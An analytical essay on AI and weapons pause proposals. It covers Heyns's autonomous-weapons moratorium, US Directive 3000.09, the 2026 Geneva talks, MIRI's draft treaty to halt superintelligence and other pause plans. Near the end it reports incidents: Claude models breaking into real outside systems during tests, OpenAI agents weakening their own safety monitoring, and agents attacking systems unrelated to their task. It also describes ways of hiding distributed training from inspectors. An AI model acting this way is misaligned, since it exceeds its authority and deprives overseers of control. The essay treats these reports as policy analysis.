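Heyns defined lethal autonomous robotics as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which work in structured and predictable surroundings. An autonomous machine can operate in an open and changing environment and may therefore behave unpredictably.

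The American Phalanx gun system, which defends warships, detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. It seems to fit the definition, and Heyns listed it among systems already in use, yet he wrote that nobody had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. He may have regarded it as automatic, or as aimed at missiles and not people, although many aircraft have crews. Sailors can interrupt it, but Heyns himself argued that the power to override means little when a machine decides faster than its supervisor can follow. Read literally, his moratorium would have required navies to switch off a last defence against missiles, because it had no exception or grandfathering clause for such systems.

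Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Harpy searches for radar transmitters. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target but not the individual radar, so it fits the definition, and Heyns called it an autonomous weapon system. Other loitering munitions may look much the same but fall outside the definition because they send video to an operator, who picks the target.

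The definition also excludes a remotely piloted drone with target recognition, as long as a person chooses what to attack. The software may find vehicles, mark them on a screen and rank them. Britain's Taranis prototype could search for and identify enemies on its own but could attack only when mission command authorised it. However, the definition treats an operator who studies each image for a minute the same as one who approves every suggestion within a second, even though in the second case the software has in practice made the selection.

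### When an update changes a weapon's status

A missile usually leaves development when a factory starts to build it, and deployment begins when a unit receives it. The software in an autonomous weapon does not have such separate stages. Engineers can train a program to recognise lorries in camera images for traffic monitoring and later use the same program for targeting. They can therefore finish most of the work before the software counts as part of a weapon, and then install it in a few minutes. Heyns pointed out that a robot can also have more than one use, since the same machine can defuse bombs or carry a weapon.

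Suppose an army has 600 remotely piloted attack drones at the front. Their software recognises vehicles, but a pilot must confirm each target. The enemy keeps jamming the radio link, so engineers write an update that lets a drone attack the best match after ten seconds without a signal. They test it in a simulator, and the army sends it to the whole fleet overnight. The army now has 600 autonomous weapons without having built, bought or moved any drones.

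Heyns's list probably covers the update as deployment, and certainly covers it as use once a drone attacks. But outsiders can't see an update, whereas other countries can track the debris from a destructive anti-satellite test. The army could also remove the update before an inspector arrived. Breaking out of the moratorium would take hours, while a navy that had sunk its battleships would need years to rebuild them.

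Some weapons may not need an update to become autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are used as semi-autonomous ones only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could change their status with an order. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that autonomy depends on the software and not on the drone that carries it.

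A ban on any weapon capable of autonomous attack may cover a large share of modern drones, while nobody can check compliance with a ban on only autonomous use before an attack. Heyns reported that experts made strong arguments for rules about intent or use, because the technology has so many purposes. He also suggested that states fit recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use. Such recordings and a log of software versions would probably be the best evidence of what a weapon had done, but the state that used the weapon would hold them and would have to agree to share them.

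### The case for stopping early, and two objections

In 2013, governments able to produce these weapons indicated that they did not currently envisage using them. Heyns answered that armed forces had at first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance. They had ruled out attacks because they feared the consequences, then changed their minds once the technology offered an advantage. He therefore wanted a pause while one was still possible. Little may be known about a technology's risks before it exists, but afterwards the people who own and profit from it may prevent effective control. He also worried that assessments of the weapons' future usefulness would attract investment and so become self-fulfilling.

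A common objection to the moratorium is that existing law suffices. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. These laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is therefore already unlawful to use where both may be present. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review new weapons for legality. The United States is not a party but has had its own review procedure since 1974.

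Each government conducts these reviews internally and does not have to disclose the results. It is also hard to assign responsibility under the existing test, which makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates if he knew or should have known that they planned a crime, when he could not have predicted what a program would do. The objection is right that indiscriminate attacks are illegal without a moratorium, but this does not settle whether a government should build a weapon while nobody knows if it can comply.

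Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, and Heyns took this seriously. A robot does not kill out of panic or revenge. A frightened soldier may shoot at a stranger who might be armed, while a robot could move closer and fire only after someone had fired at it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would make a military robot observe the laws of war. If such weapons proved better than soldiers at protecting civilians, states might even have a duty to use them.

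Heyns replied that robots have trouble judging context. They might fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, or mistake a civilian carrying a large piece of metal for a fighter. And even if each war killed fewer people, governments that risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more often, so total deaths could rise.

Field trials would help settle how well the weapons distinguish people, but his moratorium would have stopped testing. He also wrote that anyone who wanted to deploy these weapons must provide "considerable proof" that a specific use should be allowed. A government would have struggled to supply that proof without tests. An exception for supervised trials against dummy targets could have resolved the contradiction, but it would also have let the most advanced programmes continue.

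Heyns also raised the argument that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. No trial could settle this question, which he called overriding but left open. If the argument is right, it supports a permanent ban rather than a pause.

### The directive that Heyns called a form of moratorium

In November 2012 the United States adopted Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which required three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Heyns commended the directive for "imposing a form of moratorium", because it barred the development and fielding of autonomous weapons unless they went through certain procedures. It is better described as a system of permits, since the officials could approve every weapon submitted to them.

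The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive in January 2023. It kept the two approvals and changed several details.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and research, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
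| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, vice chairman |
| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | Bases and vehicles with people in them; the weapon may not select humans as targets | Also remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles; equipment targets only |
| Modified weapons | Commanders need approval to modify a weapon for use outside the exemptions | New review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
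| Waiver in urgent military need | From the deputy secretary, but not for the legal review | From the deputy secretary, with no such exception stated |

Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a person to approve each attack. Before formal development, officials must check, among other things, that the weapon can keep an attack within the intended time and area, that there are plans to test it, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The procedure doesn't cover early research, because formal development starts only after the preliminary design review or a comparable milestone.

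The rule on modified weapons is a sensible way to handle software updates. In the 600-drone example, the army would need approval both to develop the update formally and to send it out. But officials must judge whether a change is substantial, and ten small updates might together change a weapon as much as one large update. The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a good safety measure, but it also makes a weapon's status easier to change.

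It is unclear how much the directive has restrained anyone. In 2023, Breaking Defense concluded from a Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for senior review, or any that did had received a waiver. Lawfare suggests that some officials may have seen the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. If programme managers avoided the review for that reason, Heyns's description was more accurate than the directive's text suggests. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

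American policy has since moved towards faster fielding. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public. Later that month the defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

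### From a pause to two tiers

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Many of them now favour a two-tier approach, in which states would permanently prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a new protocol. It wants to ban weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Heyns had considered a similar approach in 2013, asking whether states could prohibit autonomous weapons in some situations and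 permit them in others. For example, a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might be acceptable.

Two tiers would probably solve the Phalanx problem, because a navy could keep a supervised defence against missiles under agreed conditions. The Harpy would be a harder case. It attacks equipment, but its crew does not know exactly where or when it will strike, and people may be standing next to the radar. Its status would depend on how the text defined "unpredictable".

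The approach also suits a world in which autonomous weapons already exist. The ICRC describes them as a reality and says they are spreading fast. Besides Phalanx and the Harpy, Heyns listed an American system that can automatically destroy incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and human-operated South Korean sentry robots with an automatic mode. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says weapons with autonomous functions have raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

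Outsiders often cannot tell how many attacks were autonomous, because public information does not always show what the operator did. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure includes drones flown by human pilots, so it does not measure the importance of autonomy.

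In 2013 a moratorium would mainly have blocked weapons that armies did not yet have. Today its drafters would have to either require states to give up existing systems or exempt them. Exempting a drone regardless of its software would achieve little, because an army could keep updating it. The exemption would have to be limited to existing software versions, and other states would need some way to tell which version a drone was running.

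### The 2026 talks

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The chair circulated a new draft in December 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes objections that this draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any that did not allow meaningful human control.

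According to the women's peace organisation WILPF, support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew during the March session from just over 40 states to more than 70, including a group of African states. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's later remarks to delegates. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

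The convention's review conference then met in Geneva for five days in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russian procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

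The parties reached a compromise on 21 November. The expert group will develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

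Nakamitsu has a point, because the parties had previously asked the experts only for elements of an instrument and now want them to develop the instrument itself. But the compromise suspends nothing in the meantime. Under Heyns's proposal, states would have stopped testing and deploying autonomous weapons until they agreed on rules, which would have given states that wanted the weapons a reason to finish the talks. Without that suspension, those states have an incentive to field them before 2028, much as the nuclear powers hurried to test before the 1958 moratorium.

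## A draft treaty to halt advanced AI development, clause by clause

In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out fifteen articles and the reasons for each. The team did not expect the United States or China to sign soon. Heyns left each state to work out its own pause on autonomous weapons, but this draft specifies how much training is allowed, what happens to existing models and who can grant an exception.

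### What stops

Under Article I, parties may not develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system against that definition, parties must presume that developers who exceed the training limits without permission are trying to build superintelligence.

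Article IV sets the limits in FLOP:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must report it beforehand and get approval. Smaller runs are free.

The top limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit costs around a million dollars. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶.

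Article VIII also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. An international technical body would sort this research into a controlled class, which scientists could continue under monitoring, and a prohibited class, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

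The draft also regulates hardware so that the limits can be enforced. Within 120 days, each party must find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

### Why the limits apply to training and research

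The team would have preferred to limit what models can do. But developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate beforehand how many FLOP the training will use. A finished model is also easy to copy, and once a company has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, no government can recall them.

Inspectors can also check training more easily than use. While a model is training, its chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, which requires fast connections between them. Running a finished model requires much less data exchange, so slow cables would let a data centre run existing models but make it very poor at training new ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of about 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very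 slow ones outside. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a permitted model is being used to answer schoolwork questions or to help design its successor.

This approach assumes that no existing model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe just by running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model were that dangerous, or could largely automate AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more intrusive measures. They therefore want to stop training before such a model exists.

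The draft treaty covers research because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computation. It relies on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability had been falling about threefold a year. If a capability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take C/rᵗ FLOP after t years. A limit on computation alone would therefore become less effective every year, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. The drafters consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and are not sure it could be done.

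Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different method might need few AI chips and so avoid most of the monitoring. The team calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but sees no other way to keep the limits meaningful.

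### Retraining, running and fine-tuning

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Because this is about four times the treaty's limit, nobody could train the model again from scratch, even to replace a lost copy.

Anyone could still run R1. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a small firm could run it on its own hardware without registering anything. A larger service would need to put its chips in a declared facility and let inspectors confirm that the chips were not being used to train a prohibited model.

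Suppose a hospital group wants to fine-tune an old model on medical records, using 5 × 10²² FLOP. This is half the limit for further training but five times the reporting threshold. The group would have to submit its code and a FLOP estimate, and give supervised access to the records. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The group could use only training methods on an approved list.

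Neither the draft's definition of a training run nor Article IV specifies whether successive runs on one model count together. A developer could train an old model a hundred times, using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each time for a total of 9 × 10²³, and claim that no run was large enough to report. The drafters probably did not intend this, and they could prevent it by counting all the training a model receives after the treaty takes effect.

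### Sixteen chips, four years

A cluster of exactly 16 H100s escapes registration, so the treaty depends partly on how much such a cluster can do. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and real training runs often achieve about half the theoretical speed. The time to reach the top limit is then

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds,

or four years. The draft gives two years because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. It counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so developers can't use lower precision to get round the limit. Either way, few developers would wait that long, and they would risk discovery throughout. The same cluster reaches the reporting threshold in one to two weeks.

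Better algorithms change the calculation quickly. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one to two years after it wrote about the thresholds. The table shows how two years of progress at different rates would change the limit, starting from the four-year figure.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a 10²⁴ model would then take | Time on 16 H100s | What a legal 10²⁴ run could match today |
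|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 5 months | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Under 4 days | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | About 10 hours | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Even at the threefold rate, a legal training run could produce a model better than DeepSeek-R1, which the treaty would forbid anyone to retrain. At the twentyfold rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would need too little compute to require reporting.

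Several estimates support a rate close to the lowest one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds gains of several times a year in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

The higher rates come from MIRI's own team. In December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compared models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached the same benchmark scores with progressively less computation. One way of averaging the results gave a 60-fold yearly fall in the computation needed, and another gave 16-fold. The author's best guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be between twofold and 200-fold. A critic replied that the method was unreliable because the results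 for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. But the critic also thought threefold was too low, and their forecast for one capability level implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year.

These figures measure different things. The post measures catch-up, or how cheaply a developer can match what a bigger model has already done. This is the right measure for judging how long a cap will keep existing capabilities expensive, but it is less useful for judging when someone might build superintelligence, which no developer has yet done. Some catch-up also comes from distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. The treaty would leave the large models running, so distillation could continue unless the technical body kept it off the approved list. It would stop helping once the small models came close to the large ones, because there would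 be no better model to copy.

A cap might also slow progress in algorithms. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that MIT FutureTech researchers found most past efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Developers would benefit less from such innovations under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The revision of April 2026

The definition of a cluster in the first version of the draft had a weakness. A violator could spread a training run over thousands of small sites, each below 16 H100s, and connect them through the internet. The draft already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network.

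MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) closes part of the gap by counting memory as well as speed. A site must now register if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. If a chip had as much memory as an H100 but a fifth of its speed, a site could hold 80 of them without registering under the old definition, but only 16 under the new one. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

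Cheating would still be possible. According to one of the papers in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference research, less than $4 billion of hardware in small, unregistered sites could carry out a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Several governments could afford this. MIRI is relying on such a project being hard to keep secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any technician could report it. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

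### What freezes and what goes into reverse

| What exists | What the draft does with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models | Owners may keep running them | Grandfathered |
| The abilities of those models | Further training limited to 10²³ FLOP | Nearly frozen |
| New models | Training limited to 10²⁴ FLOP | Cut to below the current frontier |
| Large AI clusters | Owners keep the chips, in monitored facilities | Kept on conditions |
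| AI chip production | May continue under monitoring | Can still grow |
| Training methods | Approved list above 10²² FLOP; much research restricted | Frozen |

The draft treaty sets a limit on future development that is below existing practice, but no one has to delete a model or scrap a chip. The drafters cite the 1922 naval treaty as a precedent for such a limit, though that treaty also required countries to scrap dozens of ships. A large existing AI model would be treated like HMS Hood, which Britain kept although it exceeded the new limit.

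The rule therefore favours whoever already has the best models. When the draft appeared, the largest training runs had reached roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times what the rule would allow a newcomer. American companies could keep selling access to those models, while a French or Indian competitor could not train anything comparable. Under Article XIII, officials of the technical body may test newly trained models, but governments gain no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. A latecomer could use published models such as R1, but would otherwise face the disadvantage Pakistan complains of in the fissile material talks. The drafters could reduce this inequality by requiring owners to offer access on equal terms.

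Keeping the chips also lets a state break out of the treaty quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours and 5 × 10²⁶ in about four months. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy the chips and close the factories, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the loss would be too great, since the same chips run the models people already use, and that inspectors could give enough warning. Enough warning is plausible for a large, known data centre, provided other governments are prepared to act within weeks.

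### Carve-outs, the whitelist and two vetoes

The technical body may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. An exception can permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would help the hospital in the earlier example.

The list is open-ended, and the draft gives no test for whether an activity is safe. A car company might argue that its vehicles need a model that understands speech, road signs and human behaviour, which would be close to a general-purpose model. The West African arms convention lists grounds for refusing an exemption. A similar list in this treaty could exclude models that have broad abilities unrelated to their stated purpose, or that are skilled at AI research.

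The technique whitelist allows training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only methods that the technical body has approved. MIRI expects it to contain methods that existed before the agreement, so an unfamiliar algorithm would alert inspectors to illegal research. The whitelist would also stop developers from using a new method that made models safer until the body had approved it.

American and Chinese officials can block decisions at several levels. Inspectors from both countries must approve each run above 10²² FLOP. The Executive Council at first consists only of the two governments. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread this power much more widely.

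| | Companion draft to the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the UN Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May start after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency extends its review | Needs written approval from both countries' inspectors |
| Carve-outs | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, subject to either country's veto |
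| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Information on declared runs | Goes to parties only if there is a breach | Goes to the United States and China |

The later version is more realistic about power, because neither government is likely to let 13 others outvote it on a matter it regards as vital. But other countries would have to show their code to two foreign governments whose companies compete with theirs, and either government could refuse a run without giving a reason. The draft limits the copying of data but provides no appeal to an independent body.

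The vetoes also weaken enforcement against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. A challenge inspection, which lets inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours, needs the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. The AI draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence services to keep checking independently.

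Either government could use its veto to let the training limit weaken. If algorithms improve faster than expected, the director-general can lower the FLOP thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

States outside the treaty could not use these exceptions. Parties would generally refuse to sell them AI chips, and Article XII would authorise sanctions, sabotage of computer systems and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state trying to build superintelligence. Parties can agree not to treat such action against themselves as aggression, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined, so a strike on its territory would still need a justification under the UN Charter.

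### Are the models of 2026 safe to keep?

The draft grandfathers every model that exists when the treaty takes effect. In August 2025, its drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence just by running. A treaty signed in December 2026 would let developers keep much stronger models than the ones the drafters had in mind.

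The treaty's training limits would not restrict running thousands of copies of a trained model as agents, because that is inference. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). OpenAI published the solution in September 2026.

AI research may be harder to automate, because testing an idea for a better training method usually requires expensive experiments. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. These results suggest that models cannot yet replace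 human AI researchers. However, a treaty that stopped a few thousand people from doing this research but left millions of chips free to run agents would work only if inspectors knew what the agents were working on.

The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. When MIRI set its thresholds, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help. Hong and colleagues' later laboratory trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that newer model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons.

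Models also caused incidents during tests and ordinary work. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they were not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The treaty would not have prevented these incidents because the models were already trained.

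These incidents show that the treaty needs rules on inference, especially for large groups of agents. None came close to a catastrophe, so they do not show that governments should withdraw today's models. Article VIII's research prohibitions already apply to any entity in a party's territory and would presumably cover research that a company had its agents do, but the draft's verification methods are mainly designed to detect training. Peter Barnett of MIRI, one of the drafters, anticipated the problem in a 2026 paper, warning that governments could lose the ability to impose effective restrictions if they wait until models can automate AI research.

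Because the cut-off is the treaty's starting date, developers would also have a reason to rush large training runs before then. With an earlier cut-off, governments could require companies to stop running newer models kept on their own servers, but it would be too late to withdraw models whose weights they had published.

### Lost benefits

A halt would mean giving up the benefits that better general-purpose models might have brought to medicine, science and the economy. The team replies that existing models would remain available, narrow AI could keep improving, and exceptions would allow larger projects with clear benefits. It aims to permit the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, and it argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice.

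If the risk is that high, the conclusion is hard to reject. But the reply probably understates what the treaty would sacrifice, because it assumes that developers can get many of the benefits from specialised systems. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem suggest that some of the largest scientific gains may come from general reasoning, which the treaty would hold back. People who put the risk far below 10 per cent would need an estimate of those gains to judge the treaty, and the draft does not include one.

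### Surveillance and the freedom to do research

The treaty would require governments to track chips, inspect data centres and monitor the employment of some scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence could concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. They add that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict sensitive exports. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and control by several governments.

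This comparison is relevant, but it does not address the fear among researchers in authoritarian states that officials will use the treaty as an excuse to question or detain people. The draft lets a researcher's own government observe interviews by foreign inspectors to prevent misconduct. This helps protect the researcher from abuse by the inspectors, but it also makes it harder for the researcher to speak freely. The whistleblower rules are better because they cover family members and allow anonymous reports.

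The restrictions on research affect more people. The drafters estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that a few hundred of them are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many work on methods that could make training more efficient. A statistician who finds a faster way to fit models might not know whether it would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed for a general-purpose system. The treaty would let researchers ask the technical body, which could also later change which research is restricted.

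In reply, the team points to existing limits on dangerous knowledge. Since 1946, American law has automatically treated information about nuclear weapon design as restricted, even if a private citizen discovers it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Neither precedent fits well. The Asilomar rules were voluntary, and the US Supreme Court has never fully tested the nuclear rule, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. AI methods are also far more widely known than bomb designs were in 1946.

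Heyns left research off his list of activities to suspend, partly out of respect for scientific freedom. MIRI's team has a better reason to include it, because a limit on computation fails if algorithms keep improving. The more effectively governments restrict a small number of researchers, the longer they can avoid monitoring everyone else's computers.

### Whether FLOP measure the danger

Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. If someone found a method that needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, they could run it on 16 H100s in an afternoon without having to tell an inspector. MIRI accepts that its numbers are guesses. It compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. The comparison supports a low limit, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough. Article XIII therefore lets the technical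 body test legally trained models and recommend new limits if those models are more capable than expected.

Inspectors also have to measure what the chips are doing. Another of MIRI's 2026 papers describes software that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on it. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that such methods would probably be hard to use against a state trying to disguise its work. They thought that verification was feasible with enough political will and physical access, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development.

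Article VII of the draft requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors cannot adequately verify. The promise that existing models can keep running therefore depends on how quickly inspectors learn to verify what chips are doing. Until they do, many data centres might have to shut down in the first months of the treaty.

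## Other AI pause proposals: what stops, what keeps growing, and how the pause ends

Most other proposals to pause AI are much less detailed than MIRI's draft treaty. Their supporters disagree about what should stop, and few proposals specify who would decide to start again. Most would also let companies add chips during the pause. An economic model from November 2026 suggests that this could make an agreement harder to keep each month.

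### Five proposals for stopping or slowing

In October 2025 a group of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, politicians and religious leaders called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. As Hunt, a former British minister, explains in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, they wanted the prohibition to last until scientists agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported doing it. The group did not say who would judge whether both conditions had been met.

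Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty. Miotti thinks governments could enforce it because the industry depends on so few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. But better algorithms and smaller hardware could end this advantage within a few years. Miotti gives no condition for lifting the ban, which fits the view that no technical way of controlling such systems is in sight, but a government would still need a plan in case researchers found one.

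Both prohibitions apply only to superintelligence, so any company could claim that its next model was not superintelligent. MIRI's draft addresses this by also limiting training and research.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a broader and earlier halt. In September 2026, according to Mint, he asked Presidents Trump and Xi to discuss a treaty that would temporarily halt the development of advanced AI and prevent superintelligence. He has also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Keeping the two measures separate would let governments resume ordinary AI development without lifting the ban. However, the reported appeal gave no date or condition for ending the temporary halt.

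Sanders was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants to slow development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps:

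- outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with the same kind of access as employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

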